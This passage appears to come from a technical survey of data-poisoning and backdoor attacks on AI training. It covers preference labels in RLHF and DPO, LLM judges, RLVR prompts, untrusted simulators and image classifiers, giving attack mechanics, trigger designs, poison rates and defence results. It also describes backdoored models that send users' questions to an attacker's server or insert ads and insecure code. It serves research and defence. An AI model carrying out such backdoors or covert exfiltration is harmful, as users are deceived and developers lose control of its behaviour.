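| Loss | 0.127 | 2.127 |
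| Pull on the gap | 0.119, widening it | 0.881, narrowing it |

The reversed pair produces a gradient 7.4 times as large as the correctly labelled pair does, because the model already favours the correct answer, so the correct label changes it little. This difference develops during training. At the start of DPO, π and π_ref are identical, so every gap is zero and both labels have a weight of 0.5.

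Even if each reversed label pulls strongly on the model, a small share of them cannot outweigh a large majority of correct labels. If a share *q* of similar pairs have reversed labels, the opposing pulls balance when the better response scores log((1 − *q*)/*q*) higher than the worse one. With 5% reversed, that gap is about 2.9. The worse response scores higher only when more than half the labels are reversed.

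A trigger removes this obstacle for the same reason as in fine-tuning: no honest pair contains it, so none pulls the other way.

### A universal jailbreak backdoor

Rando and Tramèr (2023) ran an early test of such an attack on RLHF in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful prompts, adds a trigger to each, and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The attacker wants the model to comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger. They simulated the attack on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset.

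The table shows how often the smaller reward model gave the higher score to the response that the original annotator preferred.

| Poisoned pairs | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 212 pairs was enough to make the reward model favour the harmful response more than half the time. Changing the final language model required poisoning about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 pairs, at both model sizes. Rando and Tramèr judged this change by the scores a clean reward model gave to answers to 224 test prompts, so they do not give an attack success rate.

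PPO dampens the attack partly because the attacker no longer supplies or labels the responses. The language model writes its own, and if it hardly ever writes a harmful one, the poisoned reward has little to reinforce. The trigger is also rare, appearing in one PPO prompt in 200 when 0.5% of the pairs are poisoned. The reward signal seems weak too, since at that poisoning rate the reward model still scores the safer response higher in 42.5% of triggered pairs.

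A poison rate of 3% was enough to implant the backdoor when PPO ran twice over the data, or when all the poisoned prompts were about murder. The murder-only backdoor worked poorly on other topics, but the full attack, when it succeeded, extended to topics that the poisoned data didn't cover. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not produce such a general backdoor.

Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts during PPO and doesn't check the labels. If the developer used fresh prompts, the language model would never encounter the trigger during PPO, and the attack would probably need more poisoned data or fail.

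### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who can see the whole dataset can flip the labels that most affect training. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) trained a model on clean data with DPO and ranked the pairs by the gap the model had learned between the preferred and rejected responses. They added a trigger to the pairs with the largest gaps and reversed their labels. As the worked example shows, reversing the labels on these pairs affects training most.

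GPT-4 rated the poisoned models' answers to triggered prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). These are the ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data:

| Poisoned pairs | Chosen at random | Chosen by gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is easier to poison than PPO. With randomly chosen pairs, they found that both needed 4–5% of the data to be poisoned, but DPO needed far less when the pairs were well chosen. About 210 such pairs did as much harm as 1,700 random ones. For reward models, Rando and Tramèr found no consistent gain from choosing the most harmful pairs.

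To select pairs, the attacker also needs the clean dataset and a copy of the model to train on it. The best pairs often differ between models, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, two other open models. An annotator who sees only their own pairs could not make this selection. Without a trigger, even well-chosen pairs had to make up about 25% of the data for the attack to work, which fits the earlier calculation that honest labels outweigh a minority of reversed ones.

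In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) poisoned 5% of the preference data and needed no trigger, because they chose a goal that few honest labels contradict. The goal was to make a model write longer answers, which cost users more when the provider charges by the token. Their method, RankPoison, starts with pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter response. It keeps the pairs whose responses a clean reward model scores about equally on safety, then reverses the labels of those whose responses differ most in length. It doesn't change the text of the prompts or responses.

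The attack raised the average answer length of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 63 to 86 tokens. The poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's in 73% of comparisons, against 57% when the attacker picked pairs at random from those whose preferred response was shorter. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for the random version, so a safety test would be less likely to reveal this attack than the random one.

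The poison only had to remove the reward model's mild bias towards short answers, rather than create a strong bias towards long ones. The clean reward model gave the longer response the higher score in 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%.

### Poisoning two stages

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, from June 2026, combined poisoned preference data with poisoned SFT data. The researchers used Llama-3 8B and the 1.7B, 4B and 8B Qwen3 models. The SFT data contained 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. To poison a sample, the researchers added a trigger to the end of the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. For preference training, they used the same Anthropic dataset as Rando and Tramèr and reversed the preference labels on prompts containing the trigger.

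The researchers gave each finished model 250 harmful requests with the trigger and counted a success whenever it complied, even if it only agreed to help and gave no harmful detail. The SFT column gives poisoned samples as a share of the refusal examples, so 2% is only 90 samples.

| Poisoned SFT refusals | Poisoned preference pairs | Preference training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | – | None yet | Over 90% |
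| Up to 4% | 0% | DPO | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | DPO | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | DPO | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | DPO | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | DPO | 60.8% |
| 2% | 0% | PPO | Near zero |
| 0% | 5% | PPO | Near zero |
| 2% | 5% | PPO | High, except in Qwen3 1.7B |

With PPO, neither attack did much alone, but together they worked on every model except the smallest. The paper calls this the "single-attacker illusion", meaning that testing one training stage at a time underestimates the danger. This applies less to DPO, where poisoned preferences alone reached 92.8%.

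These results are better evidence than Pathmanathan and colleagues' that DPO is easier to poison than PPO, because the attacker picked pairs at random in both pipelines. The comparison still isn't exact, because the DPO runs updated all of the model's weights, while the PPO runs updated only a small set of added weights.

The paper also reports that splitting a fixed poisoning budget of 1.5% between SFT and DPO works better than using it all on DPO. But these are percentages of different datasets. If the researchers used the whole preference dataset, the split attack took about 23 SFT samples and 425 preference pairs, and the DPO-only attack took about 640 pairs. The split attack would then have done better with 30% fewer poisoned samples, which makes the result more impressive. However, the difference in success rate is 18 of the 250 test requests, which could vary from one training run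 to the next.

Poisoning 5% of the reward model's training data failed here, which is odd because Rando and Tramèr had succeeded with the same share. For simplicity, their main experiments also used the poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning, so theirs may have been a two-stage attack too. They state that the attack works even with clean fine-tuning data, but the newer result casts doubt on this.

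### Deactivated or removed?

According to *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training deactivates a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning but doesn't remove it, because the backdoor becomes active again when the preference data are poisoned too. The two-stage runs don't establish this. In the PPO runs, the backdoor still worked on over 90% of triggered requests when poisoned preference training began, so that training may only have maintained it. To demonstrate reactivation, researchers would have to deactivate the backdoor with clean training first and then restore it.

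The paper's three-stage experiment comes close to testing the claim that clean DPO only suppresses an SFT backdoor, and the result goes against it. Models with an SFT backdoor went through clean DPO and then PPO with 5% poisoned preference pairs, and the backdoor did not return. However, a backdoor planted during DPO persisted through the same poisoned PPO. This suggests that clean DPO removed the SFT backdoor, or at least suppressed it too deeply for this amount of poison to restore it.

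In another experiment in the paper, the SFT and preference attackers used different triggers. After poisoned DPO, the SFT trigger made answers only slightly more harmful, and after poisoned PPO it had no measurable effect. The strong combined results all came from a single attacker using the same trigger in both stages, so uncoordinated attackers who poison different stages would probably gain little from each other.

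A success rate near zero still doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* found that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that rarely activates, though it did not test backdoors that had been through DPO. *Sleeper Agents* and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* both found that clean preference training doesn't always suppress a backdoor.

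### Votes from users and AI judges

Some developers also train models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of ordinary users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user could exploit this without writing any responses. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the answer when it picks the false one. The randomness matters because the user can't upvote a falsehood the model never produces, and upvotes would teach the model nothing if it already produced the falsehood every time.

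The researchers tested the idea on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, mainly using KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. When the attacker could write training examples directly, 200 poisoned samples out of 2,000 (10%) made the model choose a falsehood about an invented creature in 97% of multiple-choice trials. Its general knowledge score barely changed, at 62.9% against 63.2%. Attacks that used only prompts and votes also worked, and could make the model write insecure code. But one user could contribute far less than 10% of a popular chatbot's feedback. Hillel and colleagues cite findings from other training stages that the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, but this may not hold for votes.

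Developers increasingly use a language model instead of human annotators to judge which response is better. An attacker can corrupt many labels at once by tampering with the judge's written scoring guide, or rubric. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) had a program search for rubric edits that kept the judge's accuracy on a benchmark but lowered it on other data. The edits read like normal improvements. They cut accuracy on the other data by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness, and models trained with DPO on the resulting labels picked up the bias. Combining several judges or checking the rubric on more benchmarks reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

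Attackers can also poison the judge's training data. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of these data and tripled the scores the judge gave to the attacker's model. Merging the judge with other models brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

Judges can also pass on traits unrelated to what they are judging. In Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues' *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), one copy of a model wrote number sequences and another copy, told that it loved a certain animal, compared them. Training on the comparisons made the first copy favour that animal more, and reversing the labels made it favour the animal less. The effect was uneven across animals, and the labels were designed to isolate the judge's bias. An ordinary judge's labels would mostly reflect the quality of the responses.

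In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) instead used the judge's full score to train small models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* argues that GRPO resists preference poisoning because a program supplies the scores, but in Kim and Choi's experiments a language model supplied them. The judge's favourite animal influenced the student in 17 of 46 valid set-ups. The shifts were tiny and hardly changed which animal the student named, and judges from a different model family had no detectable influence. But when the judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the student's answers picked up some of those traits.

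### Protecting preference data

Rando and Tramèr note that one annotator could write the prompt and another rank the responses, which would be a simple defence against their attack. Suppose 5% of annotators are dishonest and share a trigger, and the developer assigns the rankings at random. The trigger would then lose its main advantage, because honest annotators would label about 95% of the triggered prompts correctly. By the earlier formula, the reward gap would settle at about 2.9 in favour of the safer response.

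Filters that look for unusual samples have done poorly. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three developed for image classifiers, based on the model's internal representations, gradients and losses, and none found most of the poisoned samples. To defend against RankPoison, Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of pairs with the highest loss. The poisoned model's answers were still longer in 65% of comparisons, down from 73%, and harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. RankPoison picks pairs with a small reward gap, where reversing the label adds little loss, so most of the pairs the filter removed were probably correctly labelled pairs that were hard for the model to rank.

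Trim-K, the method in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), removes the *K* pairs that could do the most damage if their labels were reversed, without trying to identify which labels actually were. *K* is the largest number of reversed labels the developer expects. In a simplified kind of model, the developer can calculate the potential damage before training, because reversing a label changes the pull by exactly 1, whatever the gap. In the worked example, the pull changed from 0.119 in one direction to 0.881 in the other.

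In a test with 30% of 160,000 labels reversed, Trim-K reduced the resulting model's divergence from one trained on clean data. The divergence fell from 0.155 to 0.018, but the attacker in that test had flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Against an attacker with a specific target, trimming reduced the divergence by only 9.3% compared with the same training without trimming. When the attacker flips fewer labels, trimming can do more harm than the attack because it also removes honest data.

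Checking labels can't stop an attacker who leaves every label unchanged and only chooses which pairs to include. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that DPO on pairs selected this way can give a model a chosen trait, even when a different model guided the selection. It also tested SALVE, a program that searches for a written instruction that would explain the pattern in the data. On pairs selected to make a model malicious, SALVE recovered an instruction to act as a malevolent AI. A developer could check a purchased dataset with such a search without knowing what to look for.

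## Can reinforcement learning with checked answers be poisoned?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares each answer with a reference answer or runs it through tests, and gives correct answers a reward, usually 1. Because annotators don't label the answers, an attacker can't reverse labels and must find another way to influence which answers are rewarded.

### How GRPO assigns credit

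The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each problem, and GRPO compares each answer's reward *r*_i with the rewards of the whole group:

*A*_i = (*r*_i − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

*A*_i is called the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In the version that *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) gives, the model maximises the average of

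min(ρ_i · *A*_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*_i) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here ρ_i is the probability the current model gives to the answer, divided by the probability the model gave to it when writing it. Clipping this ratio limits how much one answer can change the model in a single round. The KL term penalises drift from the earlier model, as in RLHF.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

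| Answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 |
| 6 incorrect | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 |

Each answer's single advantage applies to every token in it. If both correct answers contain an advertisement and the other six do not, training makes the advertisement more likely along with the correct reasoning. If the advertisement is in one of the correct answers and three of the incorrect ones, the effects roughly cancel, because 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 is about zero. An attacker therefore needs the unwanted behaviour to occur at a higher rate in rewarded answers than in the rest.

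The rewards also have to differ within the group. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Is there anything left to corrupt?

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* argues that RLVR is safe. It calls GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction" because no outside preference labels enter the training. It assumes that one developer runs the training on trusted machines. The paper is correct about preference labels, but the problems, reference answers and checking program can still come from outside.

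Wrong reference answers are the closest equivalent of reversed labels. Researchers disagree about how much harm they do. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes earlier work in which models improved even though up to 40% of rewards were randomly reversed. It argues that real checkers follow fixed rules, so their errors aren't random. A wrong reference answer produces the same wrong reward every time. On a dataset with real errors, techniques meant to stabilise training did no better than ordinary GRPO.

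*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) draws a similar distinction between random and repeated errors. It cites experiments in which random errors at rates up to 15% did little damage, but those experiments drew new errors on each pass through the data, so the errors could average out. The paper itself studies weak software tests that repeatedly accept the same kinds of wrong solution.

These studies examine accidental errors. An attacker who changed reference answers at random would probably do less damage than the error rate suggests. If the model never gives the false answer, the whole group of sampled answers scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A false answer does harm mainly when it matches a mistake the model already makes.

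A faulty checker gives an attacker more opportunity because it affects every problem it marks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic bugs into checkers for maths, code and structured tool calls, and found that simple optimisation methods learned to earn high rewards with incorrect answers. It recommends testing checkers with many unusual inputs before training, which should also reveal some deliberate bugs.

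### Poisoned prompts with an honest checker

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can poison the model just by adding prompts to the training set, without tampering with the checker or supplying wrong reference answers. Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request so that the model tends to solve the problem only when it also complies with the request. If it refuses, it gets no reward. The checker grades only the solution, and does so correctly, but the reward also reinforces the harmful text in the same answer.

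The researchers added 200 poisoned samples to sets of about 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 coding tasks. The poisoned share averaged 2%, but was about 2.4% in the maths set. They then trained five models with GRPO and tested them on harmful requests containing the trigger. An attack counted as successful if at least one of eight answers was harmful.

| Model | Before training | Maths | Science | Code |
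|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.1% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

The paper's abstract reports an average loss of safety of 73%, but the success rates in the table average 69%, 55 percentage points higher than before training.

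Even that overstates the poison's effect. The 13.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matches its average on requests without the trigger, but the same unpoisoned model gave harmful answers to about 23% of requests when the researchers added the trigger. The trigger is a long set of instructions, and it seems to work as a weak jailbreak even on a model never trained on it.

The counting rule also raises the figures. If every request carried the same risk, a 13% chance per answer would produce the 67.1% in the table. The actual chance is probably higher, because Guo and colleagues report that this model's mean score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35.

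Without the trigger, the poisoned models scored within 0.6 points of models trained on clean data on safety, and solved problems about equally well. The attack also worked on a small reasoning model, with success rates of 84.2% after maths training and 79.6% after coding training. As in the fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the data. Training on the 200 poisoned samples alone gave nearly the same success rates as mixing them with thousands of clean problems.

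Guo and colleagues argue that backdoors from RLVR are more dangerous than those from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They compared the two on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 200 poisoned samples for each. The SFT backdoor worked better on familiar kinds of harmful request (78.8% against 68.9%), but the RLVR backdoor worked much better on unfamiliar ones, such as harmful tasks for agents (81.9% against 38.9%). Some of the difference may come from the triggers, because the SFT attack used a single made-up word while the RLVR attack used a longer trigger that gives the model instructions that apply to any request.

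The same problem affects the tests of defences. The researchers tried four, and the RLVR backdoor still succeeded 56.5–61.5% of the time. Two of the four, designed specifically against backdoors, cut the SFT backdoor's success rate to 28.5% and 23.5%. One of these two compares the model's output with that of a second model and assumes that the trigger doesn't affect the second model. A trigger that also influences unpoisoned models weakens that assumption.

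More importantly, all four defences act on the finished model or its prompts, and none checks the training data, where this attack is easiest to see. Harmful requests don't belong in a maths dataset, and a filter for harmful text might find most of the 200 samples. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the long trigger is easier to detect than the short ones used in SFT attacks. Their attack therefore depends on a developer training on problems from an outside source without reading or filtering them. That may be common with public datasets, but it is much easier to fix than a flaw in GRPO would be.

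### Answers from untrusted participants

Writing many answers to every problem takes a lot of computing power, so some projects share the work among participants who don't know each other. Each participant writes answers and sends them to the others, and everyone trains on the combined set. An attacker who joins can therefore write some of the training answers directly.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning with checked answers can be poisoned. Four participants, one of them malicious, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters on maths or coding. The malicious participant submitted correct answers that contained extra material. The other participants' models learned this material along with the correct answers, even though copying it earned them no reward.

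The advantage formula shows how much one participant can do. Suppose only the poisoned answers are correct, and they make up a share *f* of the group. Each has an advantage of √((1 − *f*)/*f*), so their combined weight is

*f* · √((1 − *f*)/*f*) = √(*f*(1 − *f*))

This is highest, at 0.5, when half the answers are poisoned, and still 0.4 when only a fifth are. It shrinks as the honest answers improve and falls to zero if every answer is correct. The attack should therefore work best early in training or on hard problems. Most of the attacks did take longer to succeed on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was better at the tasks.

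Blagoev and colleagues also proposed two checks on incoming answers. In the first, each participant runs the answer through their own model and rejects it if any token is not among the 50 most likely at that point. In the second, a separate language model with 14 billion parameters judges whether the answer contains anything wrong or irrelevant, and a rejected answer earns no reward.

| Planted behaviour | Result without a check | Probability check | Judge |
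|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the reasoning | Nearly 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false sum | About 90% | Failed | Models learned it, then unlearned it |
| Use of the attacker's code library | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | More than twice the length | Failed | Failed |

The probability check failed on the false sum because a small model already assigns the wrong digit a fairly high probability. It also failed on the long answers because the attacker picked the longest of the model's own answers. A length limit would help but could also cut off legitimate answers to hard problems.

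The check also requires all participants to have the same model. *F-TIS* (2026) points out that if participants exchange only answers, even models that start out identical drift apart, because computers round numbers slightly differently. An honest answer may then look unlikely to another participant's model.

The judge works with different models, but it rejects some good solutions and accepts some bad ones. It accepted only about 75% of good honest solutions. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 96% of them but also let through 37% of the answers with the planted phrase. When the model in training acted as its own judge, it learned to accept everything. A stronger KL penalty gave little protection and slowed honest learning.

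The attackers in these tests did not know about the checks or try to evade them. Blagoev and colleagues note that a real attacker could write answers that manipulate the judge, so the table probably shows the checks' best-case performance. Hiding the reference answers from participants doesn't help much. When the attacker guessed each answer by taking the most common of several attempts, the two attacks tested this way worked about as well as they did with the reference answers.

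### Poisoned environments

Reinforcement learning also trains robots and game-playing programs, usually in a simulator. The agent observes its simulated surroundings and chooses an action, and a reward function scores the result. Attackers can plant a trigger in what the agent observes. In the attacks that *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) reviews, the triggers include a patch on a camera image and a particular series of moves by an opponent. Most earlier attacks also changed the rewards, so that the attacker's chosen action scored well whenever the trigger was present.

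Someone who only supplies the simulator often can't change the rewards, because the developer calculates them separately. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that such a supplier can still poison the agent. Their simulator occasionally shows the agent a trigger. If the agent then takes the attacker's chosen action, the simulation carries on normally. Otherwise, the simulator replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones, which usually leads to a poor score. Every reward is accurate, but the agent learns to take the attacker's action when it sees the trigger, because doing so lets it keep control.

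The researchers proved that the best possible strategy in such a simulator always obeys the trigger and is also the best strategy for the real task when the trigger is absent. The proof assumes that acting at random is never a good strategy, which is true of most tasks anyone would train a robot for.

In three simulated movement tasks, with the trigger in 1% of time steps, agents poisoned by the simulator attack took the chosen action in 92.4–98.5% of triggered states and otherwise did about as well as unpoisoned agents. Two attacks with full access to the rewards reached at most 65.5%, but Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both from tasks with a fixed list of actions, which may have weakened them. On four Atari games, which do have a fixed list, one of these two attacks reached 100% on every game, while the simulator attack reached 97.6–99.9%.

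The researchers also trained a small wheeled robot to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. In simulation it obeyed the trigger 92.3% of the time. In demonstrations with the trained model on a real robot, the trigger made it accelerate and crash, but the success rate applies only to the simulation. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) adds that most studies let the attacker control everything the agent observes, while a real robot has other sensors that the attacker can't reach. In the three movement tasks, for example, the trigger was an extra number in the agent's input, which no real object could produce.

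Language-model agents also learn in environments that other people may have built, such as collections of coding tasks. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* explains that GRPO works the same way on a long series of actions as on a single answer. Every step in a successful attempt therefore gets the same credit, including steps that did not contribute to it. If an environment made tasks easier to complete after a certain action, training would reinforce that action. Rathbun and colleagues did not test this on language models, where replacing an agent's actions with random ones would probably be easier to notice because a developer can read the commands and compare them with the results.

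*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* reports the closest test on language models, which used an outside server instead of a tampered environment. Two models fine-tuned on poisoned data had learned to send the user's question to the attacker's server, but at first they did so on at most 0.2% of prompts. The server returned correct answers, so the models earned more reward by using it than by working alone.

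The training problems, rewards and GRPO code were clean, but Qwen3-8B went from never contacting the server in the first 144 training steps to contacting it on nearly every problem by step 300. By the end, it also did so about 20% of the time on kinds of question that were not in the training data. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 98% in training and 13% on other questions. In Qwen3-8B, answers that used the server had a higher advantage before they became common, which is evidence that the reward caused the increase.

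The server could also change the model's answers when the model worked without it. In one test, it prompted Qwen3-8B to include a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer with each correct answer. The brand then appeared in 68% of the model's answers to new questions about printers, up from 7%. With insecure code in place of the advertisement, the share of insecure answers rose from 6% to 72%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement, but a version of the backdoor that only sent out users' questions still worked on it.

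These conditions favour an attacker. The server held the reference answer to every training and test question, which is realistic only if the developer uses public datasets. Clean training did not strengthen a backdoor planted at a poison rate of 2%. However, the paper's appendix puts the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data below 1%, so it is unclear how much poison the attack needs.

The attack also needs agents that can reach the internet during training, so blocking outside connections would stop it. Reading transcripts worked much less well. A language model auditor flagged 22 transcripts, and only one contained a call to the server. A log of the addresses that agents contact would be much easier to check than transcripts.

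## How does poisoning work through images, alone or paired with text?

Changes to an image can be harder to see than changes to text, where an attacker has to alter whole words and a reader can see every change. An image is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 to 255 for each colour of each pixel, and an attacker can shift any of them by a few steps without a visible effect. A model's output varies smoothly with these numbers, so the attacker can easily calculate which way to shift each one.

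Suppose a model computes one feature of an image as a weighted sum of its 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). The values run from 0 to 1, and every weight is +1/388 or −1/388. If the attacker moves each value by 8 of the 255 steps, or 0.031, always in the direction that raises the sum, the feature changes by

150,528 × 0.031 / 388 ≈ 12

Random noise of the same strength typically changes it by about 0.03. The planned change has almost 400 times the effect but is no easier to see. Researchers usually set a limit, ε, on how far any pixel value may move. An ε of 8 allows a move of up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

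*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) covers 65 works on attacks against models that combine text with other kinds of input. Of these, 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio. Only 11 deal with attacks on training.

### Poison with correct labels

The BadNets attack described earlier puts wrong labels on its poisoned images, so a reviewer who looked at one would see a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a way to keep the labels correct. The attacker picks a target, which is the image the finished model should get wrong, and a base image from the class the model should mistake it for. A program then searches for the poisoned image

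*p* = argmin_x ‖f(*x*) − f(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here *t* is the target, *b* is the base, and f(*x*) is the list of features that the network's last layer uses to classify image *x*. "Argmin" means the *x* that makes the sum as small as possible. The first term is small when the poisoned image's features are close to the target's, and the second is small when its pixels are close to the base's. The factor β sets the balance between them. Shafahi and colleagues call the result a feature collision.

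Suppose the target is a photo of a fish and the base is a photo of a dog. The poisoned image looks like a dog, so a reviewer labels it "dog", but its features are almost the same as the fish photo's. For the model to classify it as a dog, training has to move the boundary between the two classes, and the fish photo tends to end up on the dog side too. The attacker never alters the fish photo, which isn't in the training data.

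The researchers tested this on Inception v3, a public image classifier. They froze all of its layers except the last, which they retrained on 1,800 photos of dogs and fish plus one poisoned image. The attack worked on all 1,099 targets, and accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. It succeeded every time partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could always fit the poisoned image exactly. The attacker also had to know the frozen layers, which is realistic when developers build on the same few public networks.

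A single poisoned image failed when Shafahi and colleagues let every layer train. The network adjusted its early layers until the poisoned dog image had dog features again, and it still classified the target fish as a fish. To prevent this, they made 50 poisoned images from different base images and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the bases were dogs. The researchers judged the overlay hard to recognise at 30% opacity and noticeable at 50%. The network started from weights learned on clean data, so the test didn't cover training from scratch.

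### Matching gradients instead of features

A network that starts from random weights has no settled features to collide with. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, therefore aimed at the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. If the attacker could add the target to the training data with the wrong label, its gradient would teach the mistake directly. Geiping and colleagues instead alter correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in the same direction, by minimising

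*B* = 1 − cos(∇L(target, wrong label), Σ ∇L(poisoned image, correct label))

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The attacker needs only the images to be altered and one network already trained on clean data, and does not need the rest of the training set.

The researchers proved that if the two gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, ordinary training also makes the model more confident in the wrong label. The proof assumes the alignment, which the attacker calculates for one set of weights, although the victim's network passes through many others during training. In the experiments, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training.

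They then compared attack methods on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with 1% of the images poisoned:

| Method | Six-layer network (ε = 32) | ResNet-18, with 18 layers (ε = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| MetaPoison, which simulates training steps | 35% | 43% |
| Bullseye, a later version of feature collision | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision as in *Poison Frogs!* | 53% | 1% |

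Each figure is an average over only ten targets, but feature collision's drop in performance on the deeper network is too large to be due to chance.

Gradient matching also worked on ImageNet, which has over a million photos. Altering 0.05% of them, or roughly 640, with an ε of 8 made a newly trained ResNet-18 misclassify the target 80% of the time. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor. The researchers estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

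The attack depends on guessing how the victim will train. Many developers randomly crop and flip images during training, and this cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose to 91% when the attacker simulated the cropping and flipping while making the poison. Poison made for ResNet-18 with an ε of 8 worked 45% of the time on that network but only 8% on VGG11, an older design. Preparing the poison on three designs at once raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. Against Google's commercial AutoML service, with a much larger ε of 32, the attacker's label became the top answer in one run out of five.

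Outlier filters don't help much, because the poisoned images' features are spread out like those of clean images. Geiping and colleagues found that such filters did little better than guessing.

### Captions instead of labels

Models such as OpenAI's CLIP learn from images and their captions, mostly collected from the web, so there are no annotators to check the labels. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network does the same for each caption. Training compares every image in a batch of *N* pairs with every caption in it, and minimises

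−log [exp(*s*_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(*s*_ij / τ)]

Here *s*_ij is the similarity between the embeddings of image *i* and caption *j*, and τ controls how sharply the model distinguishes between captions. The loss is low when the model can pick out an image's own caption from all *N*. A second term measures how well the model picks out the image for each caption. Training with both terms is called contrastive training. The trained model can classify an image by comparing it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest.

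An attacker can poison a model trained on images and captions by pairing images with captions that name the wrong thing. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes a targeted attack, which pairs one chosen image with such captions, and a backdoor attack, which adds a trigger to random images before pairing them with such captions. The attacker can find captions in the training data that contain the desired class name, or build them from 80 standard descriptions that CLIP's developers used.

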